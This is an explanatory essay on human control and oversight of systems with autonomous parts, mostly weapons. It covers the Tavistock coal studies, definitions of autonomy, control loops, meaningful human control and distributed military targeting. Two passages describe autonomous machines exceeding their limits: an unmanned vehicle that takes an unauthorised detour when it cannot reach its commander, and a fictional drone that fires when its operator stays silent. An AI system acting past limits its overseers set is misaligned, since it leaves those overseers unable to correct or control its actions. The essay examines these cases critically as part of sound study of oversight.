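# Human control over socio-technical systems that include autonomous technical components

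## What is a socio-technical system, and what changes when part of it acts on its own?

A socio-technical system is an arrangement of people, procedures, organisation and machines that produce a result together and cannot be understood separately. Examples include airlines, hospitals, power stations and warships. Many of these systems now contain autonomous components, which are machines or programs that, once someone has started them, sense, decide and act within their task without a person directing each step. Human control over such a system means that people can make informed choices in time to bring about or prevent what it does. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and soldiers have written about what this control requires, and much of their writing concerns weapons. The idea that machines and the people around them form a single system comes from coal mining and is older than most autonomous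 machines.

### The coal faces

In 1949 researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London began to study the newly nationalised British coal industry, which was mechanising fast. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity did not keep pace with mechanisation, that men were leaving the pits in large numbers, and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had handled the whole cycle of getting coal and managed themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method put large numbers of men on one long face, gave each man a single task, and left supervisors to coordinate the tasks. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, described how the change affected the men and their work. IEEE's overview, *Sociotechnical systems*, treats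 their paper as the founding text of the field.

Ken Bamforth, a former miner, visited his old colliery and found a seam where the men had gone back to self-managing groups while keeping the newer equipment. Absence there was low and output high, but one colliery is weak evidence. In a later quantitative study, *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay note. On the other face, which the researchers called composite, 41 men formed one group, shared one pay note equally, and arranged their own rotation among tasks and shifts.

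The conventional groups unintentionally made extra work for each other. Cuttermen, whose pay depended on yards cut, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, whose pay depended on tons, set the roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move the conveyor on the next shift. Nobody complained, because the men who did the extra work were paid for it. This work took up a quarter of all working time at the face. Work ran behind schedule in 69 per cent of cycles on the conventional face and in 5 per cent on the composite one, where any man who finished early could go on to the next task. When the conventional face fell behind, only management could get it back on schedule. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0 per cent of possible shifts, against 8.2 per cent on the composite face. The conventional face reached 67 per cent of its estimated potential output, against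 95 per cent for the composite face.

Two faces are a small sample. The coal differed in thickness, so the output figures depend on the researchers' own estimates of what each face could yield, and the 67 per cent figure is not adjusted for the conventional face's poorer haulage. Pay differed as well as the organisation of the work, so the effect of each alone cannot be known. The comparison does show that the machinery had not determined the organisation, because two quite different ways of working fitted the same equipment, one much better than the other.

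The Tavistock researchers drew from this the principle of joint design, or joint optimisation, that designers should develop the technical and social parts of a system together, looking for the best match between them. An engineer who perfects the machine first and then fits people around it may get a worse result than either part would suggest. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, applies the principle to artificial intelligence. He argues, for instance, that making an AI system understandable depends on the colleagues who work alongside it as well as on its technical features.

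Joint design also affects who has power, which may be why it spread slowly. According to Trist, the regional coal board stopped the research at Bamforth's old colliery because it feared the consequences of groups of miners becoming more autonomous while it was trying to tighten managerial control.

### Automation and autonomy

Around 1960, Tavistock researchers studied chemical plants and power stations and found that workers there no longer took part directly in the process. Instead, they adjusted, interpreted and monitored the equipment that did the physical work. This is automation in the ordinary sense, in which a machine carries out a task that a person would otherwise do.

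Autonomy is supposed to mean more than automation, but experts disagree about how much more. A useful test case is the close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun such as the American Phalanx that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Engineers developed these guns in the 1970s without any artificial intelligence. Once the crew switches one to automatic, it searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches preset limits on speed and angle of approach, even if that is a friendly aircraft. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* compares the gun with several definitions. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and the gun clearly meets this definition. NATO's definition also requires "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness", which the gun has only on a generous reading. The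 engineer David Kaber has a stricter definition, which requires viability (the machine can keep working in its environment), independence (it needs no help from others) and self-governance (it sets its own goals and strategy). By his definition the gun is only automated, because it cannot set its own goals.

Kaber treats autonomy as all or nothing and calls "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. Schraagen thinks no present weapon meets this definition and no responsible commander would want one that did. His alternative, bounded autonomy, borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason sensibly only within a simplified model of a world too complex for them. On this view, a machine acts independently only within a simplified model of its surroundings and within limits that people have set. It may be viable for some functions and for a short time, and it may need no help so long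 as its preset parameters hold.

Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and it describes how a machine performs a particular function in a particular setting, not the machine as a whole. A ship's gun may be given wide latitude in selecting which of several missiles to shoot first, but no control over whether the ship is at war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes unmanned combat aircraft designed to fly largely by themselves while a human pilot nearby oversees any use of force. Whether such an aircraft is autonomous depends on which function is meant. The setting matters as much as the function, because a car that drives itself well on dry, sunny streets may be unable to do so in a snowstorm.

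Schraagen then distinguishes platform autonomy (what the machine does by itself after activation) from what he calls mission autonomy (the human work of deciding its task and limits). He concludes that people remain in control because they set the limits. This conclusion is too hasty, since limits suit the conditions people had in mind when they set them, and conditions change. Schraagen replies that proper testing would expose a machine that behaves in unintended ways, but he grants later in the same chapter that test conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use.

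### The parts of a control loop

Breaking control into its parts helps show what people stand to lose. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who study safety management in nuclear power, argue that a controller needs four things to succeed: a goal, a way to observe the system, a model of it, and a way to act on it. Control then runs as a loop in which the controller observes, compares the observation with the goal, uses the model to work out what would close the gap, acts, and observes again.

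Suppose an operator has to keep the liquid in a tank between two marks, using a gauge and an inlet valve. There are four ways to lose control of the tank:

- **Observation.** The gauge sticks. The level climbs while the reading stays where it was, and the operator sees no reason to do anything.
- **Model.** A maintenance crew re-routes a pipe and tells nobody. Gauge and valve both work, but the valve now feeds a different tank.
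- **Action.** The valve jams, or closes too slowly for the rate at which liquid is coming in. The operator knows exactly what is wrong and can only watch.
- **Goal.** The plant switches to a product that foams, and nobody sets new marks. The operator holds the old level perfectly and the tank overflows.

All four are necessary, so strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a better gauge does not help an operator whose valve is jammed. A person who is formally in charge but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome has only nominal control.

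*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It counts the inability to change a goal, which engineers tend to take as given, as a loss of control in its own right. The controller must also have enough capacity, including enough time, to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces, and the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. The conventional coal face failed to meet this last requirement because one group maximised yards, another maximised tons, and only management looked after the cycle. On this account, disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no machine gains it.

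An autonomous component adds a second control loop. The machine runs the inner loop with its own sensors, model and means of acting, often faster than a person could follow. People run the outer loop, where they have to control the machine together with its surroundings. The outer loop needs the same four parts. People must be able to see what the machine is doing, understand how it behaves, and stop or redirect it, and they must know what they want from it.

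### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of autonomous machines usually describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. A human *in the loop* approves each action before the machine takes it. A human *on the loop* watches the machine work and can step in, which is also called supervisory control. A human *out of the loop* cannot intervene once the machine has started. Schraagen's main operational example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies over an area until it detects a radar that fits its criteria and then dives into it. More recently, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

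The Pentagon sorts weapons differently, in a policy called Directive 3000.09. The categories here come from its 2023 version, which the White House in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon selects targets itself after activation. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that an operator can override.

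Just Security roughly matches semi-autonomous to "in the loop" and operator-supervised to "on the loop". The match is only rough because the Pentagon classifies weapons by who chose the target, while the loop terms describe whether a person can still intervene. A guided missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picked its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch.

The hardware alone also doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Phalanx is normally under an operator's direct control, but it becomes an autonomous weapon when the operator, facing more missiles than a person can track, switches it to automatic. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, so the drone was being used as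 a semi-autonomous weapon, though a change of orders could quickly make it an autonomous one.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the loop language. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and it suggests that a person watches over each weapon continuously, which is untrue even of many conventional weapons. It also blurs two levels of decision. A commander authorises the use of force and approves a mission, and someone else, perhaps much later, launches a missile. Both exercise judgement. If the missile then finds its target unaided, no human is in the loop at that stage, but humans still made the decisions to use force and to launch. Schraagen, drawing on the military-law researcher Merel Ekelhof, adds that choosing targets can occupy hundreds of people for months. Engineers also set the machine's parameters and other staff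 test it, so a picture of one person in one loop leaves out most of the people who shape the result.

Horowitz, who advocates faster adoption, prefers to emphasise human judgement before launch, but that judgement can become outdated before the weapon strikes. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person selected the formation as the target, but it no longer exists. The directive's wording leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks. The time between a human decision and its effect therefore matters at least as much as whether a human made a decision, but the loop terms leave it out.

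### What remains for people

A person must know what is going on before stepping in. Psychologists call this situational awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined by three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a driver supervising a car that steers and brakes by itself notices brake lights beyond a bend. She understands that the traffic has stopped and that the car's sensors cannot yet have detected it, and she foresees that the car will not slow down in time. If she only noticed the lights, she would act too late. In the control loop, the first level is observation, and the other two depend on a good model of both the road and the car.

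Someone who drives by hand has to maintain this awareness to drive at all, but someone who supervises the machine does not, at least until something goes wrong, and long periods of watching tend to erode it. Designers give the machine the cases they can specify in advance, which are most of them, and leave people the situations that nobody foresaw or that fall outside the machine's limits. People often have to deal with these at short notice, after hours with nothing to do. They also remain responsible for the outcome. In one of Horowitz's examples, an unmanned aircraft identifies enemy bombers and fires on them by itself, and the commander who authorised the mission answers for the result. The commander therefore still needs some way to direct what the aircraft does.

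## When does a person count as being in control?

Writers on human control disagree about how much power to direct a machine is enough. An invented case makes their accounts easier to compare.

A sergeant sits in a control room several kilometres from an army base. A drone circles over the road to the base, and its software looks for vehicles that may be about to attack. It detects a truck and proposes a strike. The sergeant's screen shows a still picture of the truck, the label "hostile" and a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has ten seconds to press "approve" before the proposal lapses, and she presses it after six. She had two days of training on the system, and nobody told her how often it mistakes a farmer's truck for an attacker's.

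The sergeant is clearly in the loop, since the drone cannot fire without her. Whether she is in control is harder to say.

### Pressing a button without understanding

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that began using it in 2013 in papers on autonomous weapons. Many governments that had resisted a ban quickly adopted the phrase. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) suggests they did so because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomous" means.

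*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) explained the idea of meaningful human control to delegates at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

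The sergeant comes close to being that person. Ten seconds is not in itself too short, because Roff and Moyes let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting. But they also ask that the user understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will work, and that the technology be predictable, reliable and open to questioning. The sergeant knows what outcome the army wants, but she knows little about the software and only what one picture shows of the truck.

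Roff and Moyes also insist on human control over each attack. A general's standing orders are not enough, because the laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions for civilians. A commander can also predict less of what a machine will do when it operates over a wider area and for longer. Roff and Moyes would therefore object if the sergeant's button approved strikes on every hostile vehicle on the road until nightfall. They admit, however, that nobody has settled in practice where one attack ends and the next begins. An attack may involve several targets, and the law does not say how far apart these may be.

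### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on the moral philosophy of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help a stranger but cannot make himself do it fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two tests into conditions for control, which they call *tracking* and *tracing*.

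A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. This is a claim about what the system would do if things were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the drone it means at least the following:

- If the truck were carrying a bomb to the base, the software would propose a strike.
- If the truck were carrying farm workers, the software would not propose one.
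- If the commander had new reasons, such as a school opening beside the road, the proposals would change to fit them.

A system's good record is not enough to show that a person is in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that had learned to classify trucks as hostile because they drove at night could have an equally good record and the same defect.

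The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver was in no state to choose well at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. If the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that moral decisions are up to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine, nobody meets the condition because no one person has both kinds of understanding. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

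A system can meet both conditions without anyone watching it, because people can arrange in advance for its behaviour to follow their reasons. They can do this partly by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps them out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, who hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But the two also thought in 2018 that existing machines could not track the distinctions the laws of war require, and they doubted that commanders understood such machines well enough to meet the tracing condition.

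In the invented case, whether the system is under meaningful human control therefore depends mostly on people the sergeant may never have met. If the software can tell bombers from farmers on that road, and the officer who deployed it knows its limits and accepts responsibility for it, the system may be under such control even though the sergeant pressed the button blindly. Without such an officer, giving her a minute instead of ten seconds would do little good.

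A person can also be in control in this sense while doing evil. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack meets both conditions, since the weapon serves her reasons and she understands what she is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They claim that control is necessary for good conduct, not that it is sufficient.

The usual objection to tracking and tracing is that they are hard to measure. Tracking depends on what a system would do in situations that have not occurred, so a log of past strikes cannot show whether the condition is met. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the conditions also do not specify whose reasons count when people's reasons conflict, or whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing its inner workings. This was left open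 on purpose so that the framework could fit many fields.

Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons sometimes do not single out one best action. If the truck is speeding and its driver ignores a signal to stop, the soldiers' safety favours a strike, the chance that he is a frightened civilian counts against it, and perhaps nothing determines which reason is stronger. Software that proposes a strike and software that does not could then both count as responding to the relevant reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* sensibly treats tracking as a matter of degree, but the definition does not supply a scale for measuring it.

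### Six dimensions and nominal control

Military researchers have produced a list that is easier to apply. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) lists six dimensions of control that Boardman and Fiona Butcher published in 2019, after working with a NATO team. Each is a matter of degree, and the sergeant does poorly on most of them.

| Dimension | The sergeant's position |
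|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | She can approve the strike or let it lapse. She cannot ask for a second look. |
| Power to affect the system's behaviour | She can stop one strike at a time. She cannot change what the software looks for. |
| Time to decide and act | Ten seconds is enough to read the screen but not to check it. |
| Understanding of the situation | She has one still picture. |
| Understanding of the system | She sees a score, with no grounds for it and no error rate. |
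| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | She cannot tell which trucks it will get wrong. |

A later NATO research group, HFM-330, drew on these dimensions for its working definition, under which people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI-based system's immediate or future effects. The sergeant has time to make a choice, but hardly an informed one.

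The definition also shows that how much time a person needs depends on what they know. Ten seconds might be plenty for someone who had watched the road all morning and knew which trucks the software tends to misjudge. The list helps identify what is wrong with an arrangement, and designers can turn it into requirements. But it has no pass mark and no rule for whether a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another.

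The power to affect behaviour includes setting limits beforehand, which is known as prior control. Boardman and McNeish think this may be the only feasible kind of control when an enemy jams communications, the machine has to react too fast for a person, or there are too many machines to supervise. The officer who decided where the drone may search therefore has some control that the sergeant lacks.

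According to Boardman and McNeish, delegates at the UN talks have recently begun to discuss nominal control as the opposite of meaningful control. An organisation may include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as a "moral crumple zone" that takes the blame when the machine fails. The sergeant's control is only partly nominal, because she can always prevent a strike by not pressing the button. But she has no good grounds for deciding whether to press it, so her approval adds very little to the software's proposal.

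People seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw drones, one of which crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are reports of feelings, and people can be wrong about how much influence they have. Still, philosophers usually require both knowledge and causal influence before they hold someone responsible.

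### Effective oversight

Outside the armed forces the usual term is human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when oversight is effective, taking its main purpose to be the reduction of risk. They concluded that an overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does.
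- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy this ability, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

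The sergeant has causal power and, if she is rested, self-control, but her epistemic access is poor. Again, the short time only partly explains this. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a factory robot who sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision and as effective oversight, though it takes a fraction of a second. The factory overseer can see the danger and knows what the button will do. The sergeant has ten seconds, but she doesn't know what is in the truck or how far to trust the label.

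Her intentions could also go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a machine may stop overriding it if they expect to struggle to explain why. If the army asked the sergeant to justify every proposal she let lapse, she might start approving doubtful ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds that good job design can help meet them, for instance by making the work satisfying enough that people want to do it well.

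On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This is awkward for employers such as the army, which cannot make the sergeant morally responsible through her job description if she had no way of knowing that the truck belonged to a farmer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a broader framework, written by researchers who met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Its test is how far oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, whereas the four conditions concern the overseer's position. A well-informed and well-meaning overseer who never catches a mistake would meet the conditions but fail this test. To apply the test to the sergeant, the army would have to count how many wrong and how many right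 proposals she stops.

The framework also separates the people who use an AI system to do a task from those who oversee it. In its medical example, a radiologist who reviews the system's warnings and decides on treatment is doing the task, and a senior radiologist who audits those decisions is overseeing it. By analogy, the sergeant is a user, and the army still needs an overseer to check her and the software together. The framework is not quite consistent, because Gaube and colleagues elsewhere give a radiologist who corrects a single AI-written report as an example of real-time oversight. They are surely right, though, that some oversight has to take place over weeks, because someone has to enforce the rules, notice when the software is getting worse and have it retrained, and nobody can do these things within ten seconds.

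### Where the verdicts differ

On all these accounts, people must be able to make a difference and somebody must understand what the system is doing; a person's presence is not enough. Most of the accounts also treat control as a matter of degree. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) adds that it varies with the setting and with the competence of both the people and the machines. In the present case, the sergeant is ill-informed and nobody behind her is better informed, so control is inadequate on every account. If the case is changed slightly, the accounts lead to different conclusions.

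In the first case, an expert officer has tested the software on that road, confined its use to that road and accepted responsibility for it, but the sergeant knows no more than before. This may be enough for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Roff and Moyes would still object, because an officer's earlier decision to deploy the drone cannot replace legal judgement about this attack. The HFM-330 definition refers to "humans" without specifying which ones, so it could support either answer. Under the four conditions, the sergeant is an ineffective overseer, however safe the officer has made the system.

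If the sergeant had excellent information and plenty of time but hated the local farmers, she would score well on all six dimensions, none of which concerns her motives. But Sterz and colleagues would call her oversight ineffective.

A third change is to treat the operator's silence as consent. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a fictional drone that gives its operators fifteen seconds to authorise a strike on a vehicle before it enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when, with one second left, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Article 36's original 2013 report rules this out because it requires a positive human action to start an attack. The answer under the four conditions is less clear. The operator had a real option to refuse, but only if they could decide in less than fifteen seconds. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask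 only about the operator, and would also ask about the developers and the planner who let the drone strike on its own in remote areas.

Much of this disagreement arises because tracking and tracing are tests of a whole arrangement of people and machines, while the four conditions are a test of one person in it. People can therefore have control of the drone even though the sergeant does not. An army needs the first kind of test to find out whether the drone is safe to use, and the second to find out whether it may fairly blame the sergeant.

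### The dispute over the term

Some critics think "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful in law. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's (ICRC) blog, observed that the phrase had won broad support by leaving open what it means. Roff and Moyes had already replied that "meaningful" is a placeholder, showing that governments still have to work out what kind of control is necessary. That is a fair defence of a term used in negotiation, but it is less help to a soldier who has to obey a rule or a court that has to enforce one.

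Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to fill the gap by identifying what official statements, policy papers and academic articles from 2013 to 2021 had in common. He found five elements: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and settings to suit the target), context control (limiting the circumstances of use), predictability and accountability. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and these limits together make the effects predictable, which in turn makes it possible to hold someone to account. In the sergeant's case, most of the work of control would therefore take place before her shift began.

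Kwik shows that there is more agreement about what the term means than its critics suggest, but he says less about how much of each element is enough. One of the article's peer reviewers praised it for isolating the few real controversies and remarked that Kwik was very reluctant to take a side on them.

The United States prefers "appropriate human judgment", the phrase in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. In its favour, the phrase describes what commanders already do and avoids suggesting that somebody watches every weapon continuously, a suggestion Horowitz dislikes in the "loop" terms. Trabucco adds that the law of armed conflict requires weapons to comply with legal obligations but does not explicitly require human control. She also thinks that making a person approve every attack loses the speed that an army would want from an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote supporters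 of "control" who find "judgment" too passive.

The supporters of "control" have the stronger argument here, because a person can judge well and still be unable to affect the outcome, for example if the situation has changed since launch. "Appropriate" is also no more precise than "meaningful". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 the UN's expert group had adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This accommodates both camps but still doesn't specify how much judgement or control is enough.

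Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. They argue that control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, since it ties a machine to human speed and to radio links that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. They would probably see the sergeant's button as the mistake. In their view, a commander should state her intent, set limits, and then let the machine act.

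Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a story about an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to consult her if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves when she hears of it later, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success.

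The story is also a good argument against them. The commander had set a limit, the machine exceeded it, and she could not intervene at the time. Armies tolerate this from human subordinates because commander and subordinate trust each other, but Hepworth and colleagues concede that such mutual trust does not extend to machines. They offer the commander's confidence in a tested machine instead. That confidence may justify a generous limit, but it is a weak reason for letting the machine decide when the limit no longer applies.

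Their criticism also applies more narrowly than they suppose, because they define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which tracking and tracing do not require. They also hold that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people always decide to build and deploy a machine. But as the example of the programmers and commanders who each understand half of what they need to shows, a chain of decisions can exist without anyone in it who understands enough.

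In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies advertise their environmental virtue without disclosing awkward facts. A robot has a real control loop, in which instructions return to the motors, but software that sorts loan applications or patients usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to do anything. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when it has only given them information. European data protection law may encourage this, since it grants some rights only to people affected by fully automated decisions.

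Wilson and colleagues argue from earlier literature and have not yet carried out their proposed study of working practice, so they cannot say how common humanwashing is. Their point about the metaphor also does not fully apply to the sergeant, because her approval does go back to the drone. But it is still worth asking, as they recommend, what effect she has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. She can stop a strike, but unless the army has compared her choices with what was in the trucks, nobody knows whether she stops the right ones.

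## Where in an organisation does control over an autonomous component sit?

Control over an autonomous component is usually divided among politicians, planners, lawyers, buyers and engineers, most of whom finish their work before the machine starts. Before the sergeant in the invented drone case saw a truck on her screen, other people had decided to defend the road, told the software what to look for and given her ten seconds to answer. Armies divided control over their weapons long before any weapon was autonomous, as in an ordinary air strike.

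### One strike, from mandate to damage report

Merel Ekelhof, writing on the ICRC blog, describes an illustrative mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. She calls the mission routine, and her research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by satellite to a set of coordinates.

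Such a strike begins with political decisions. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2020) describes this process for Dutch forces. The United Nations or NATO issues a mission mandate, which lists the mission's tasks but does not cover particular weapons. Politicians can still refuse the mission or narrow it. The mandate is the basis for the rules of engagement, which set out when and how troops may use force. Whoever writes these rules can rule out whole kinds of attack, but does so before anyone knows about the compound.

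Staff at the headquarters running the campaign then choose targets. Intelligence personnel, legal advisers and the commander examine the compound and approve it. They can still drop it from the list or ask for more information, but they do not yet consider which weapon to use. Planners later recommend a number and type of bombs that should achieve the effect without unacceptable harm to civilians. The planners can change the bomb, the aim point and the precautions, but others have already chosen the target.

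The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. The mission then follows six steps, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the target, the pilot flies to preprogrammed coordinates. Fixing it normally means confirming what it is, but he cannot see it through the cloud, so he relies on the aircraft's systems and on the earlier approval. Tracking takes no effort because the target is a building. Questions about law and civilian harm usually come up in the "target" step, but headquarters has already answered them, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates. Because the planners rated the risk to civilians as low, he may not even need to ask his tactical command for permission. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, and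 he presses the switch.

The pilot can still turn back, but he has almost no information that would give him a reason to. He never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. Once the bomb has left the aircraft, nobody can change the outcome. The damage assessment that follows can affect only later strikes, and it often amounts to checking that the bomb hit, because nobody can get a good view of the area.

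Pilots sent against targets that appear too late for full planning may know even less, and some do not know what kind of target they are attacking.

This pilot is uncomfortably close to the person Roff and Moyes described, who presses "fire" because a computer indicates that they should. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, since he does at least expect a particular effect on a known target. She would rather ask how the military organisation secures control over the important decisions. She calls the arrangement *distributed control*, meaning that control is spread over many people, and sometimes machines, at different stages.

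### The oversight grid

Verdiesen and colleagues arrange these scattered controls in a grid, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. It has three layers. The governance layer consists of the institutions that supervise, the socio-technical layer of the people who work with the weapon, and the technical layer of the weapon itself. The columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. Each of the nine boxes holds a kind of control, and the Dutch armed forces already have an instrument for each:

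| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review for parliament |
| **Socio-technical** | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can exercise different levels of control over weapon release | After-action report |
| **Technical** | Weapon control status, a setting for how much control people keep over the weapon | Guidance after launch, for the few weapons that have it | Battle damage assessment |

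The boxes in the grid depend on each other. Before deployment, decisions pass down from the mandate to the rules of engagement to the weapon's settings. Afterwards, information passes back up as the damage assessment goes into an after-action report. Dutch forces file one every time they use a weapon and send it through the military police to the public prosecutor. These reports should inform the post-mission review, which the government publishes.

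The prosecutor's role shows what Verdiesen and colleagues mean by accountability. They follow the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who considers someone accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may face consequences. The top row of the grid works less well. A national government carries out the post-mission review, but the UN or NATO writes the next mandate, so the lessons of the review often fail to reach it.

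Verdiesen and colleagues consider a weapon with *executive autonomy*, which means that it decides how to reach a goal but does not set the goal. A drone that picks its own route to coordinates chosen by its operator is an example. Most of the grid stays filled, because people still write the mandate and the rules, give the weapon its target criteria, assess the damage and file the report. But the middle box, for people's control during deployment, is empty. A forward air controller can hold back a particular weapon release, whereas nobody directs the particular actions of a fully autonomous weapon after launch. Some weapons are only partly autonomous and accept commands while they work. Verdiesen and colleagues leave open how effectively anyone could supervise these, given their speed and complexity.

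The loss is greater than the term "executive autonomy" suggests. If a commander tells a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, the weapon's decision that a particular vehicle is armoured counts as a means to that goal. In the F-16 strike, intelligence personnel, lawyers and a commander were all needed to make the equivalent decision about the compound.

Verdiesen and colleagues also identify a gap in the governance layer, where no independent institution oversees weapons during deployment. This gap also exists for weapons without autonomy. Whether the weapon is a drone or an F-16, the armed forces run the targeting process themselves, and a military court can deal with violations only afterwards. The gap matters more, though, when nobody inside the operation controls the weapon's individual actions either. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest three remedies: a monitoring process in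 the governance layer, a new mechanism for the people working with the weapon, or a technical control over the weapon's goal. They leave the choice to later research.

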